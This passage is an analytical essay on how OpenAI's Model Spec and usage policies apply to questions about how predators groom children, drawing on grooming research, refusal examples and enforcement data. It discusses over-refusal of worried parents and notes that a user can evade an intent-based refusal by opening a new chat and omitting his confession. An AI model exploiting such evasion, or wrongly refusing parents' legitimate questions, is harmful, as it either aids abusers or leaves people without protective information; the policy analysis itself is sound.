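Overnight stays distinguished abusers from harmless men outside the family, but not from harmless relatives. An answer that included this would be more detailed and fairer to grandparents, and it would contain no instructions. The groups did not differ in rates of single-parent upbringing, which earlier writers had treated as a vulnerability.

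Even a sign that is much more common among abusers may usually be innocent. Suppose that one in 200 of the men who have regular contact with a child is an abuser, and that 20% of the harmless ones do things alone with the child. If abusers are 3.4 times as likely to do so, 68% of them do. Among 10,000 men, 34 abusers and 1,990 harmless men would then show the sign, so fewer than 2% of the men who show it would be abusers. If 3% of harmless men and 60% of abusers separate a child from family and friends, about 9% of the men who do so are abusers.

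A good answer would therefore help a parent decide when to ask questions or supervise more closely, without encouraging her to accuse every coach who gives a child a lift. Jeglic and colleagues warn against treating healthy relationships as suspect, citing an analysis of 70 mentoring programmes in which mentored young people tended to do better at school and have fewer behavioural problems. But they recommend immediate investigation of the clearest sexual boundary violations.

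The study relied on adults' memories of childhood, and people who know a man was an abuser may remember his earlier kindness differently. The comparison covered only men, although women and minors also commit abuse. Because the researchers looked back at known cases, they could not test how well the signs predict abuse.

### Whether adults notice beforehand

Hindsight affects onlookers too. In *I knew it all along* (2016), Winters and Jeglic gave each of 526 students one of six versions of a story about John, a teacher who coaches a boys' baseball team, and Robbie, one of his players. The versions differed in whether they included common grooming behaviours and whether John was Robbie's uncle.

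Students who read a story in which a man named John showed grooming behaviour put the likelihood that he was a child molester at 31 out of 100 on average, compared with 17 among those whose version had no grooming. Another group read the grooming story with an added paragraph saying that John had been convicted of molesting 20 children. When the researchers asked these students how likely they would have thought this without knowing about the conviction, they answered 61 on average. Only about half of the students who read about grooming without learning of the conviction named any of John's behaviour as inappropriate.

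In the *Stages of Sexual Grooming* experiment, the same researchers tested which stages people recognise. Each of 393 students read a story with no grooming, one stage of it or all four stages that precede abuse. The students' average estimate of the likelihood that John was a molester was 13 without grooming and 17 with all four stages, and the differences between the six versions were not statistically significant. The researchers had removed some of the more conspicuous behaviour, such as Robbie sitting on John's lap, which may explain the weaker result.

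They concluded that people may be unable to spot grooming in advance, but that is a strong reading of the data. Each version had between 57 and 73 readers, and the test compared all six versions at once, so it could have missed a modest difference between two of them. Readers' answers on whether John would abuse Robbie averaged 8 without grooming and 18 with all four stages. Jeglic and colleagues also report that Spenard and Cash replicated the first experiment with 156 students and again found some ability to recognise grooming.

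A low rating isn't necessarily a mistake, either. If most men who behave like John are harmless, a rating of 31 out of 100 could be too high. The ratings measure how worried students were, but a parent mainly needs to know when a worry is worth acting on. Students reading a one-page story are also an imperfect substitute for parents who have known a coach for years.

Some adults do not recognize much plainer cases. In an Australian community survey, *Still unseen and ignored*, 10% of respondents did not believe or were not sure that manipulating a child into sending an adult a naked or semi-naked photo is grooming, sexual abuse or exploitation. Even a general description of the pattern might be new to them.

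### Whether teaching parents prevents abuse

The recognition experiments show a gap in what people notice, but the researchers didn't test whether teaching people about grooming helped. Evaluations of programmes for parents come closer to testing this. *Parental Involvement in Programs to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* (Rudolph, van Berkel and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 such evaluations from four decades. Seven were randomised trials, and ten had no comparison group.

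Parents' behaviour, their intentions and their belief that prevention works each improved in 88% to 100% of the studies that measured them, while knowledge and attitudes improved in only 50% to 56%. In one randomised trial with 45 parents, those who watched a 30-minute video with a group discussion talked to their children about abuse more than the control group. In another, with 376 parents, films about abuse led parents to respond more appropriately to an imaginary child's disclosure.

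This is some support for including protective steps as well as facts about abusers, but it is indirect, because many of the programmes lasted hours and involved a trained facilitator, while ChatGPT would give a few paragraphs. The percentages are counts of studies that found an improvement, not how large it was. Rudolph and colleagues also found high dropout, missing statistical tests and short or no follow-up.

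The review covered parents' knowledge, attitudes, confidence and behaviour, but not abuse itself. Rudolph and colleagues urge future researchers to consider measuring whether changes in these outcomes prevent abuse. A parent who talks to her child more often may well make abuse less likely or bring it to light sooner, but neither effect can be estimated from the review, so the comparison between cases prevented and cases assisted still lacks a measured figure for prevention.

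### What an abuser might learn

The recognition experiments and the programme evaluations did not measure whether descriptions of grooming help abusers. *I knew it all along* reports that 84% of the convicted abusers interviewed by Elliott and colleagues said they consistently used a series of grooming behaviours, especially if they had used them before without being caught. This is only an indirect clue, but it fits the earlier assumption that a general list would teach experienced abusers little. The interviews are less informative about people who have not yet abused a child.

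Such a person could find the research without a chatbot. Vermont's legislature has posted several of these papers online with its documents on bill H.173, including the one that lists all 42 behaviours. But a chatbot could also help him with a particular child, because unlike a journal article, it can answer his follow-up questions.

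## What turns the answer into a refusal

The assistant may give a worried parent a general answer about grooming, but not a user who says he wants to abuse a child. The October 2025 version of the OpenAI Model Spec covers this in a root-level rule, "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior". The rule prohibits guidance, instructions and actionable steps for illicit behavior, as well as improvements to a user's existing plan. Once a user indicates illicit intent, the assistant must withhold even information it would have given someone else, because helping would be "an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior".

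The rule on information hazards depends on what an answer contains, regardless of who asks. The rule on illicit behaviour can forbid even an answer that contains nothing dangerous, because it depends on what the user has revealed.

### The volume of a bomb

OpenAI illustrates the rule with two requests for the volume of a sphere with a radius of one metre. In the first, a user wants help building a spherical bomb of that size and asks for the volume to make sure they buy enough explosives. The assistant should decline to calculate quantities for explosives. In the second, a user asks only for the volume of such a bomb, and the assistant gives it (about 4.2 cubic metres).

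The first user could do the sum on a phone, so refusing does almost nothing to stop them from making a bomb. OpenAI's stated reason for the refusal is to avoid endorsing the user's plan rather than to reduce the risk.

OpenAI also marks two replies to the first user as wrong. One does the calculation. The other says it can't help with anything related to making a bomb, then gives the volume in case the user only wanted the geometry. OpenAI labels the second "Denies the intent but helps anyway". A model would make the same mistake if it told a self-declared abuser that it couldn't help him, then added that abusers in general start by befriending the parents.

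A third bomb request appears under the rule on information hazards. This user asks for the steps to build a remotely detonated bomb but doesn't mention a plan to build one. The assistant still refuses, because the steps are dangerous no matter who has them, and offers to explain how engineers approach remote activation in safe products. So either the content or the intent can be enough for a refusal, and a request for dangerous content is refused even when the user's motive is good.

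### Why a stated intention matters

"Endorsement" is a slightly odd word for a calculation. A cashier who sells a hammer doesn't endorse whatever the customer does with it. But if the customer says he is going to hit his wife with it and the cashier sells it to him anyway, the cashier has gone along with the plan, even if the shop next door also sells hammers. OpenAI presumably means "endorsement" in this sense.

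The earlier arithmetic gives a second reason to refuse. With one ill-intentioned asker in 1,000 and an uplift of one in 10,000, the harm had to be about 10 million times the benefit before refusing was better. Suppose that 90% of the people who say they want to abuse a child mean it, and the rest are joking or testing the model. The threshold then drops to about 1,100 times, and the benefit is smaller too, since hardly any of these people want to protect a child. On those numbers, refusing is right even without the endorsement argument, provided the answer helps an abuser at least a little. Telling a bomb-builder the volume of a sphere doesn't help him, so only the endorsement argument supports refusing that request.

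A user can evade the rule after a refusal by opening a new conversation, leaving out the confession and asking the luring question as a parent would. Determined abusers will probably just learn to keep quiet about their plans. But someone still wavering might take a helpful answer as a sign that his plan is nothing unusual, and a refusal gives the assistant a chance to say something better.

Two of OpenAI's examples suggest how the assistant should respond when a user expresses harmful intent. When a user says only "I want to shoot someone", the compliant reply suggests talking to someone he trusts or seeking professional support. OpenAI labels a bare refusal "minor issues" and treats asking whether he already has a gun as a violation. In the other example, a user is considering joining ISIS because the group says it defends traditions. OpenAI rejects a reply explaining that people who join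 often go through several stages, such as radicalization, recruitment and travel, though a student could reasonably get that reply. Researchers also describe grooming in stages, and by analogy the assistant shouldn't recite those to a man who says he is thinking of approaching a child.

A man may say that his thoughts about children frighten him and that he wants to avoid acting on them. He has not indicated illicit intent, and the assistant should direct him to specialist help.

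OpenAI's guidance on tone is a bit uneven. In a note beside the refusal to help amplify a pathogen, OpenAI writes that "a hard refusal is appropriate for malicious intent", which seems to favour a short answer. The difference may be that the pathogen user wanted a method, while the user who talked of shooting someone hadn't asked for anything. Someone who demands a plan for abusing a child could presumably get a short answer too, though adding a line about where to find help would do no harm.

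### The ban on sexual content involving minors

The Model Spec has a separate root-level rule against sexual content involving minors, the only category of content it calls "prohibited". The assistant must never produce such content, even when transforming text the user supplied. It also may not introduce the content, elaborate on it, endorse it, justify it or suggest other ways to get it. The rule applies to fiction and to text in code or another language.

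On its own, the ban would make it hard to explain how predators lure children, because any account of grooming has to mention that the aim is sexual abuse. OpenAI therefore allows non-graphic discussion in a factual tone for education, including sex education, and non-graphic references to rape or abuse when people describe harm they have suffered. The assistant may tell a parent that abusers sometimes introduce sexual talk before any touching, or talk with a woman about how her uncle abused her, but it may not depict the abuse in graphic detail.

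The ban doesn't replace the rule on illicit behaviour, because a plan for befriending a boy and keeping his parents out of the way may contain no sexual words. A filter that relied on sexual vocabulary could allow that plan and block the woman's question.

### Seven requests

The October 2025 Model Spec does not include any of the seven requests below as a worked example, so every outcome in the table is an inference from its text.

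| Request | Governing rule | Likely outcome (inferred) | Nearest printed example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent worried about a coach asks how predators lure children | Good faith; information hazards | An answer with warning signs and protective steps | The shopkeeper |
| Someone asks the same question with no context | The same two rules | Essentially the same answer | The bomb's volume without intent |
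| A teacher wants material for a lesson on grooming | Information hazards; allowance for education | Non-graphic material suited to the pupils' age | Extremist propaganda quoted and explained |
| A novelist wants a scene in which a man grooms a girl | Ban on sexual content involving minors; information hazards | A scene with no sexual content and no usable method | The story about a pupil and a teacher |
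| A parent pastes in a suspicious chat for analysis | Allowance for analysing supplied text; ban on sexual content involving minors | An assessment that doesn't repeat sexual passages, plus next steps | The worried resident with a stranger outside |
| An adult asks how to win a particular child's trust in secret | Information hazards; illicit behaviour | No help with the secrecy, but an open alternative | The doctor's signature |
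| A user says he wants to abuse a child and asks how | Illicit behaviour | A refusal, ideally with a pointer to help | The bomb's volume with intent |

The worried parent's remark about a coach helps the assistant choose more relevant warning signs, but the assistant shouldn't tell the parent anything it would withhold from someone who gave no context.

The teacher might want a sample message from an abuser to show the class. In the propaganda example, OpenAI lets the assistant quote a short slur if the user also asks for an explanation of why it is harmful and the reply clearly labels it as propaganda. By analogy, one plain line asking a child to keep a chat private is probably acceptable with an explanation. A whole conversation in which the abuser succeeds would be closer to a script.

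The Model Spec's example of a request for a story about a pupil having sex with a teacher is a useful precedent for the novelist's case. The assistant refuses to write the sexual story but offers one about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences. A scene in which a man charms a family at a barbecue is ordinary fiction. But if the novelist keeps asking whether the approach would fool a real family, she is asking for something the novel doesn't need.

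OpenAI permits "limited requests to transform or analyze" restricted material that users supply, but the permission doesn't extend to sexual content involving minors. If the pasted chat shows a stranger sending sexual messages to a twelve-year-old, the assistant may tell the parent in non-graphic terms what kind of messages they are and why they are concerning, but it probably isn't allowed to translate them. A mother who can't read the language the stranger used would have to make do with a summary, which is a real drawback of a ban without exceptions.

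If the chat mentions a meeting tomorrow, OpenAI's rule on imminent harm also applies. In the rule's example of a stranger hanging around outside a user's home at night, the compliant reply starts by advising the user to call the emergency services. A reply in which the assistant says it is contacting the police itself is "overstepping". The parent would also have to make the call themselves.

The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbids using the company's services to predict whether an individual will commit a crime based solely on personal traits or profiling. The parent's request presumably doesn't break this rule, because assessing what a man has written to a child is not the same as profiling him. The rule is still a reason for the assistant to describe what is wrong with the messages rather than call the man an abuser.

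An adult who wants to win a child's trust in secret may have an innocent reason. He could be a neighbour who suspects that a girl's parents are hurting her and hopes she will confide in him. The assistant can't ask about his motive to decide whether to refuse, but it doesn't need to know his motive. It can decline to help with secrecy and suggest involving the parents, or a child-protection service if the parents are the worry. That advice is useful to an innocent neighbour but gives an abuser little help. A stepfather who asks how to earn his stepson's trust, without mentioning secrecy, should get an answer.

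### When intent emerges over several messages

A user might ask how predators lure children, then what parents usually fail to notice, and then about a shy nine-year-old whose mother works late. A teacher could have asked any one of these questions, but it is more worrying when one user asks all three in that order.

When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the assistant to lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters, taking into account cues such as the time between messages. OpenAI wrote this about deciding which instructions apply, not about when to be suspicious of a user, but the same approach seems right here. The assistant can refuse a later question even if it answered the earlier ones.

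Suspicion can build quickly. Suppose again that one asker in 1,000 means harm, and that those who do are 50 times as likely as the others to ask a particular follow-up. After that follow-up, the chance that the user means harm is about 5%. After a second one of the same strength, it is about 71% if the two clues are independent, which they often won't be. Follow-ups can also lower suspicion, such as when the user asks how to report a concern about a coach.

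The Model Spec doesn't say how suspicious a request must be before the assistant should refuse. The assistant should assume a request is innocent if there is a reasonable innocent explanation, but a patient abuser can nearly always provide one.

The rule on self-harm is clearer about unstated intent. It covers cases where the context strongly suggests a danger to the user, even if he never states an intention. For example, when a user who has lost his job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope, the assistant should express concern and not name a shop. The rule on illicit behaviour doesn't explicitly address unstated intent and applies when users "indicate illicit intent". An indication can be indirect, so a string of questions about when one child is alone would probably count, but a strict reader could disagree.

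A user may also confess his intent before asking a general question. After a refusal, for example, he might say he was joking and then ask how predators generally operate. The bomb example suggests that the assistant should still decline, since otherwise it would be denying the intent and helping anyway. In a very long conversation, however, the confession may drop out of the text the model can process. OpenAI shortens such conversations with a method that favours the newest and most relevant parts. A user can more easily leave the confession behind by starting a new conversation.

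OpenAI is starting to make that harder for users who seem violent. On 30 October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would be more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The announcement covered violence, not grooming. If OpenAI did the same for child abuse, a confession in one chat could affect the answer to the luring question in a later one, and so could a novelist's chapter that the system mistook for a confession.

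### What OpenAI does outside the reply

When someone abuses a legitimate answer, OpenAI treats it as human misuse and handles it through its usage policies. Since 20 November, OpenAI has prohibited "grooming, sextortion or any form of conduct based child sexual abuse" on its services. Sextortion is blackmail with sexual images. The earlier list, in OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), had only "grooming of minors". The *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the change as a clarification. People who break the rules may lose access but can appeal.

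OpenAI looks for violations by checking uploaded files against digital fingerprints of known abuse material, a technique called hash matching. It also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to detect uncatalogued material. For conversations, OpenAI uses classifiers that take context into account, and its staff review a case only when a classifier flags possible abuse. The company said in September 2025 that it reports every instance of child sexual abuse material, including uploads and requests, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and immediately bans the accounts. It also looks for banned users who return under new accounts.

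OpenAI stated no exception for a parent who uploads an abusive image as evidence. A father who finds such an image on his son's phone should take the phone to the police and not upload the image to ChatGPT.

When a request comes through another company's app, OpenAI may not know which user sent it. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* therefore encourages developers to attach "safety identifiers" to requests, which can help OpenAI detect abuse and give developers more specific feedback.

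On 16 November 2026, OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes them as interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. They appear when a user tries to prompt ChatGPT for material that sexualizes children, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but specialist support stays available. It adds that repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to OpenAI closing the account or reporting the user to the authorities.

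A 24-hour pause is much milder than the immediate ban OpenAI described a year earlier. Presumably it is for attempts less serious than those OpenAI would report at once, though the boundary is not obvious. It makes some sense for a person who has only begun to look for such material, since a warning might still deter him. OpenAI developed the warnings with groups including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation and with Joel Scanlan, a University of Tasmania researcher, according to Technopolis News. Scanlan also independently assessed how such messages performed in a trial.

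The pause could also affect a parent if the system mistook a chat she pasted for an attempt to obtain sexual material. She would lose the conversation and a day's access at a bad moment. She should keep the original messages in any case, because the police will want them.

The same announcement included a new image classifier, free for vetted organisations. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would then be about twice as likely to show abuse. At fal, an early partner, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. The classifier does not apply to typed questions.

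### What the published figures count

OpenAI files its reports through NCMEC's CyberTipline when it identifies abuse material or child endangerment. Its figures for the first half of 2025 and those in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* for the first half of 2026 are:

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content reported |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

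Both numbers rose by 69%, but the number of abusers may not have risen as much, because detection may have improved, more people may be using the products, and OpenAI can file several reports on one user or one image. The reports average roughly one piece of content each, such as an image or video. This suggests most reports concern files and few concern conversations about how to approach a child, although some reports could contain many files and others none.

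NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 21.3 million reports from all sources. Of these, 1.4 million concerned online enticement, up 158% in a year, partly because a 2024 law requires companies to report enticement in the same way as abuse material. Enticement here means communicating online with someone believed to be a child, with the intent to commit a sexual offence or abduction. A man who asks ChatGPT about predators' tactics hasn't contacted a child, so his question alone would not fit that definition.

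OpenAI also says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which may show whether any of these cases involved children.

### Whether one innocent-looking question can give someone away

Asking how predators lure children is almost certainly not enough to turn the answer into a refusal. The question includes no image, request for sexual material or statement of intent. Asking it out of concern breaks no rule, and a classifier can't tell a parent's message from an abuser's identical one without other information about the senders.

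Even with good additional information, a classifier would raise many false alarms. Suppose it used account histories to flag 60% of askers who mean harm and only 1% of the others. Among 10 million askers, 10,000 of whom mean harm, it would flag 6,000 who mean harm and 99,900 who don't. If OpenAI's staff then read the flagged chats, about 94% of the people whose chats they read would be innocent. Some parents might stop asking if they knew staff could read their chats.

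Some of the extra information could come from other companies. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has begun taking part in Lantern, a programme through which platforms exchange signals about child exploitation. If a gaming platform had caught a man sending sexual messages to children, its signal might draw attention to his ChatGPT account. The suspicion would then come from those messages rather than from his asking ChatGPT how predators lure children.

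Investigators might also find the question after an arrest. OpenAI is offering child-safety investigators a tool that helps them review long chat logs and build timelines. It says governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, a count that isn't limited to child abuse cases. A question about luring in a man's chat log could help show that he had planned what he did, but by then a child has usually come to harm.

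This weakens OpenAI's argument that its usage policies can deal with misuse. Enforcement works on people who upload abuse material, ask for it, reveal a plan or keep coming back, but someone who asks one general question and leaves gives OpenAI nothing to act on.

OpenAI could respond by telling everyone less about grooming. It already does this with past mass attacks, restricting details such as the attackers' equipment and how they obtained it. Bot Mutiny reports that these limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the details are elsewhere online. But few people need to know what equipment a gunman used to keep anyone safe, while a parent who doesn't know how grooming works may miss it.

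## What later revisions kept and changed

Since May 2024, OpenAI has revised most of the rules that govern an answer about grooming, but it has kept its argument about the shopkeeper. In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it would stop writing a blog post for every update, so readers may have to compare versions to find what changed. ChatGPT doesn't necessarily change on the day a new rule is published, because OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models.

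The table lists the changes that bear on the luring question, with their effect on a mother who asks it in ChatGPT.

| First appears | Change | Effect on her answer |
|---|---|---|
| By February 2025 | The shoplifting argument moves from a rule on legality to a rule on good intentions | None |
| By February 2025 | The information-hazard rule grows from weapons and self-harm to any illicit or harmful activity | A limit on detail |
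| September 2025 | Safe completion replaces plain refusals | None, unless the model mistakes her for an abuser |
| By October 2025 | Red-line principles name child abuse | None directly |
| December 2025 | Under-18 Principles | None, unless ChatGPT takes her for a teenager |
| August 2026 | More limits on how ChatGPT relates to teenagers; guidance on false premises | Possibly a correction, if she assumes that predators are strangers |
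| October 2026 | Five values and new guidance on context | Probably an answer better suited to her situation |

### The shoplifting argument

In the first version, OpenAI put both shoplifting examples under "Comply with applicable laws", a rule against promoting, facilitating or engaging in illegal activity. By February 2025, the argument appeared under "Assume best intentions". The October 2025 version repeats the passage word for word, including the sentence about action against the user's account.

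Under the rule about legality, the shopkeeper looked like an exception to a ban on helping thieves. The move to a rule about good intentions presents him as an ordinary person with an ordinary question, which a thief could also ask. A parent who asks about predators should get the same answer under either rule, but a data labeller who was unsure about a less clear case might well lean towards refusing under the legality rule and towards answering under the one about good intentions.

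OpenAI also strengthened the presumption of good faith, which in May 2024 was a default that developers could override. By February 2025, OpenAI had placed it at the platform level, then the highest level of authority. After that change, a developer who told a chatbot to treat every question about abuse as suspicious would probably be breaking the rule, though the developer could still limit the chatbot to a topic such as recipes. Between February and October 2025, OpenAI added the three biases about users' goals and preferences, which explain the presumption more fully but lead to the same answer.

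The February version also split the old rule on legality in two. One rule kept the name and covered the assistant's own illegal acts, while a new rule on illicit behaviour covered help for users who want to break the law. The new rule required the assistant to refuse once a user reveals illicit intent, and it contained the ban on asking about intent to decide whether to refuse. The May 2024 version had no such ban and recommended clarifying questions when a request was "markedly unclear". Until February 2025, a model following the spec could therefore have asked a mother why she wanted to know about predators, but since then it has had to answer her without asking.

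By October 2025, OpenAI had rewritten the rule on legality again. The assistant may now leave something out because local law requires it, but it must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. If a country restricted discussion of child abuse, a mother there might get a shorter answer, but she would know to look elsewhere. OpenAI says its models will still provide safety-critical information where its red-line principles require it. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if the law forbids that information.

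### The information-hazard rule

The first information-hazard rule covered only weapons of mass destruction and self-harm, and it made an exception for information that is easy to find online.

Taken literally, that rule put no limit on how much an answer could reveal about grooming. Any limit had to come from the rule on legality, which barred the assistant from doing anything to "facilitate" crime but didn't define how specific an answer could be before it counted as facilitation. The shoplifting deterrence example helped a little, because a list of methods was acceptable there.

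By February 2025, OpenAI had extended the rule to cover detailed, actionable steps for anything illicit or harmful. It had also added an instruction to give neutral facts without "strategic insights", moved self-harm to its own rule, and dropped the allowance for information that is easy to find. Between February and October 2025, OpenAI changed the rule only by adding a cross-reference to its guidance on being helpful when refusing.

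This revision probably changed what an adult may learn more than any other did. General accounts of grooming and its warning signs were acceptable both before and after it. In 2024, someone who asked for the exact words abusers use to persuade children to keep secrets could have argued that the words were in published research and that she needed them to train teachers. The later rule makes no exception for purpose or availability, so neither argument works under it. Parents lose little, but people who train police officers or social workers will have to use other sources.

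OpenAI doesn't explain why it dropped the allowance. One possible reason is that a model can combine easily found facts into a plan that is hard to find. That is a sensible worry about grooming, since a charity leaflet may describe a tactic but won't adapt it to a particular family. The drawback is that the information's being in a leaflet no longer counts in favor of the assistant repeating it.

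The May 2024 version had only a general ban on material unsuitable for work and didn't single out sexual content involving minors. The February 2025 version added a specific ban on such content, along with an allowance for non-graphic educational discussion. If anything, this more clearly permits answering parents and others who ask how predators operate.

The later revisions are worse for a mother who wants a translation of a stranger's messages to her daughter. The Model Spec of May 2024 required the assistant never to refuse to transform or analyse text that a user supplied, whatever the other rules prohibited. On a literal reading, the assistant could have translated every message. OpenAI later narrowed this exception to "limited requests" and excluded sexual content involving minors. It had good reason to do so, because abusers could have used the old exception to rework sexual material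 about children.

### Red lines that name child abuse

The February 2025 version had only a general aim of preventing serious harm. By October, OpenAI had added its red-line principles, which list child abuse among the harms its models should never facilitate, along with genocide, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It probably added them in September, when its release notes mentioned that the overview had been expanded with more context on its goals.

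The principles are in the overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers. OpenAI says the overview isn't meant as a direct instruction to the model, so the red line doesn't by itself require a refusal. The only example of child abuse the overview gives is the creation of sexual abuse material, but the term is broad enough to include grooming.

How much the red line affects the luring question depends on the word "facilitate". On the more natural reading, an answer facilitates abuse if it gives an abuser real help. OpenAI can hardly mean to include every answer that could help even one of the millions of people who might read it, because terrorism is on the same list and the same document has the assistant explain how extremist pamphlets work. The information-hazard rule already forbids answers that give an abuser real help, so the red line adds little except emphasis. It might still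 make the people who train and grade models more cautious about anything that mentions children.

### From plain refusals to safe completion

In May 2024, OpenAI wanted refusals to be one sentence long and "never preachy." The February 2025 version followed that pattern, and the typical compliant refusal was an apology followed by "I can't help with that." In September 2025, according to its release notes, OpenAI changed its refusal style to safe completion, in which the assistant withholds the dangerous part of a reply and gives what it safely can. OpenAI expected this to make replies near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent, but the notes include no figures to support that prediction.

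In February 2025, the compliant reply to a request for a pamphlet persuading young people to join ISIS was "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." By October, OpenAI had replaced it with a longer reply that declines but also explains how such pamphlets work and offers warning signs. The violating reply, which criticises ISIS but then supplies the pamphlet, is the same in both versions.

The February version of the Model Spec already permitted factual or discouraging discussion of extremism, so OpenAI didn't have to loosen its rule for the assistant to tell a teacher how ISIS recruits young people. The later change was to how the assistant treats someone who asks for something the rule doesn't allow.

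Much of the October reply, which is about recruiters, could also answer the luring question if it described abusers instead. Both exploit a young person's wish for attention or belonging, and nearby adults have a better chance of stepping in if they recognise the approach. But the printed reply is only an outline. It lists three features of the pamphlets and includes a promise of warning signs, but no signs follow. It therefore supports giving parents a general account of grooming but doesn't establish how specific the warning signs may be.

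At least eleven examples that had plain refusals in February included an alternative in October. The requests below come from some of those examples and from one that kept its plain refusal.

| Request | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for building a remotely detonated bomb | Refusal | Refusal, plus general engineering steps used in safe products |
| A story about a pupil having sex with a teacher | Refusal | Refusal, plus an offer of a story about the consequences |
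| Taunts for a gay schoolmate | Refusal | Refusal, plus an offer of jokes that put nobody down |
| A letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | Refusal | Refusal, plus an offer of a letter that isn't aimed at one person |
| How to multiply a dangerous pathogen | Refusal | Refusal |

The examples suggest that the assistant should tell the user which part of the request it can't fulfil, then look for a legitimate need close to the original request. In some examples it meets that need at once, while in others it only offers to. OpenAI says its examples demonstrate the desired style as well as the principle, so the new replies are part of the guidance.

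The example about two people on a train changed in the same direction. The February version listed both a refusal and a non-explicit scene as compliant, and by October only the scene was listed that way. But the February version already labelled a bare refusal a violation in the example where a user wanted to copy a doctor's signature for an insurance claim.

The rules already entitled an adult who asks the luring question to an answer, so safe completion matters to her when the model wrongly refuses. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million people ask, 9.99 million of them harmlessly, and that the model mistakes one in 50 harmless questions for a request to help with abuse. Under the old style of refusal, about 200,000 people would get only an apology. If the model followed the pamphlet example, they would still get a general explanation and some warning signs. Abusers whom the model refused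 would get these too, but they could have got the same information by asking as a parent would.

This approach is in some tension with the rule on illicit intent, which treats refusing and then giving the information anyway as a violation.

The best explanation is probably that the pamphlet request reveals less about the user's intent than it seems to. The user types only a short phrase, mentions no plan, and could be a student with a badly worded assignment. A man who says he wants to abuse a child has revealed much more, so a safe completion for him would direct him to help and would not describe how grooming works.

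### Rules for teenagers

Until December 2025, the main question about the asker was whether she meant harm. The Under-18 Principles added the question of whether she might be a child herself. In OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the company lists four commitments for users aged 13 to 17:

- Put their safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals.
- Encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of support.
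- Treat them like teenagers, without condescension and without pretending they are adults.
- Set clear expectations about what the assistant will do.

The principles add to the existing rules without replacing them. In higher-risk conversations, teenagers should get stronger guardrails, safer alternatives and encouragement to seek support from people they trust. Under the release notes, the assistant should also refuse to take part in sexualised roleplay or "any efforts to conceal harm". The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

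According to a copy of the December text on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, the wider system may tell the model to follow the Under-18 Principles in a particular conversation. The model therefore doesn't have to work out the user's age from the conversation alone. One of OpenAI's reasons for having a system level below root is to vary rules by user characteristics such as age.

The system can get an adult's age wrong. OpenAI said in December that if it wasn't confident about someone's age, it would default to the under-18 experience and let adults verify theirs. A mother who asks how predators lure children could therefore get a reply that encourages her to talk to a parent. She would probably still learn the main warning signs, but the advice on what to do next would be of little use to her. Verifying her age should solve this, if she realises that the system has treated her as under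 18.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Users are placed there automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Under the updated principles, which go beyond blocking romantic roleplay, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

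Those limits don't directly address questions about predators, but they affect how credible a chatbot's answers are. An abuser may try to become the only person a child confides in, and a chatbot that encouraged the same dependence would be less credible when it warned about that tactic.

The August launch also included a reminder in ChatGPT for Teens not to share private or sensitive images. This could help a girl whom someone is pressuring for photos, but only if she uploads them to ChatGPT first. As part of the same launch, OpenAI began publishing tests of how its models perform against standards for teenagers. The listed areas include self-harm, violence and sexual content, but not grooming, so a model could do well on the tests and still handle the luring question badly.

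The August update to the Model Spec also clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises, including those in adults' questions. A father who asks how strangers lure children into cars may be assuming that strangers are the main danger. A good answer would address his question about strangers and add that abusers are often people the family knows. The general rules already allowed this correction, so the update probably only makes it more likely.

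### What a 14-year-old should be told

OpenAI's summaries of the Under-18 Principles don't mention questions about how predators lure children, so the answer has to come from the four commitments. A 14-year-old who asks this should get an answer. The commitment to put her safety first supports answering, even if it might look like a reason to avoid the subject, because she is among the people an abuser might approach and a refusal could leave her with nobody to ask. A refusal might also suggest that the subject is shameful, which is roughly what an abuser would want her to think.

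An answer to a 14-year-old can include largely the same facts as an answer to a parent, but it should describe them from her position. She needs to know what the child might experience, while a parent needs to know what they might notice about an adult near their child.

| Part of the answer | For a parent | For a 14-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| General pattern | Abusers often build trust with the child and the family before crossing boundaries | Someone can be kind for a long time and still be unsafe |
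| Warning signs | An adult who keeps arranging to be alone with the child | Someone older who wants secrets kept, brings up sex or asks for private photos |
| Blame | Tell the child that abuse is never the child's fault | It isn't your fault, even if you replied, accepted a present or sent a photo |
| Next step | Ask open questions, supervise more closely and report serious concerns | Tell an adult you trust, and contact emergency services if you are in danger now |

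The reply should be non-graphic and fairly short. It should probably leave out research on which children are most at risk, because a lonely 14-year-old could read it as a prediction about herself or a hint that the abuse was her fault.

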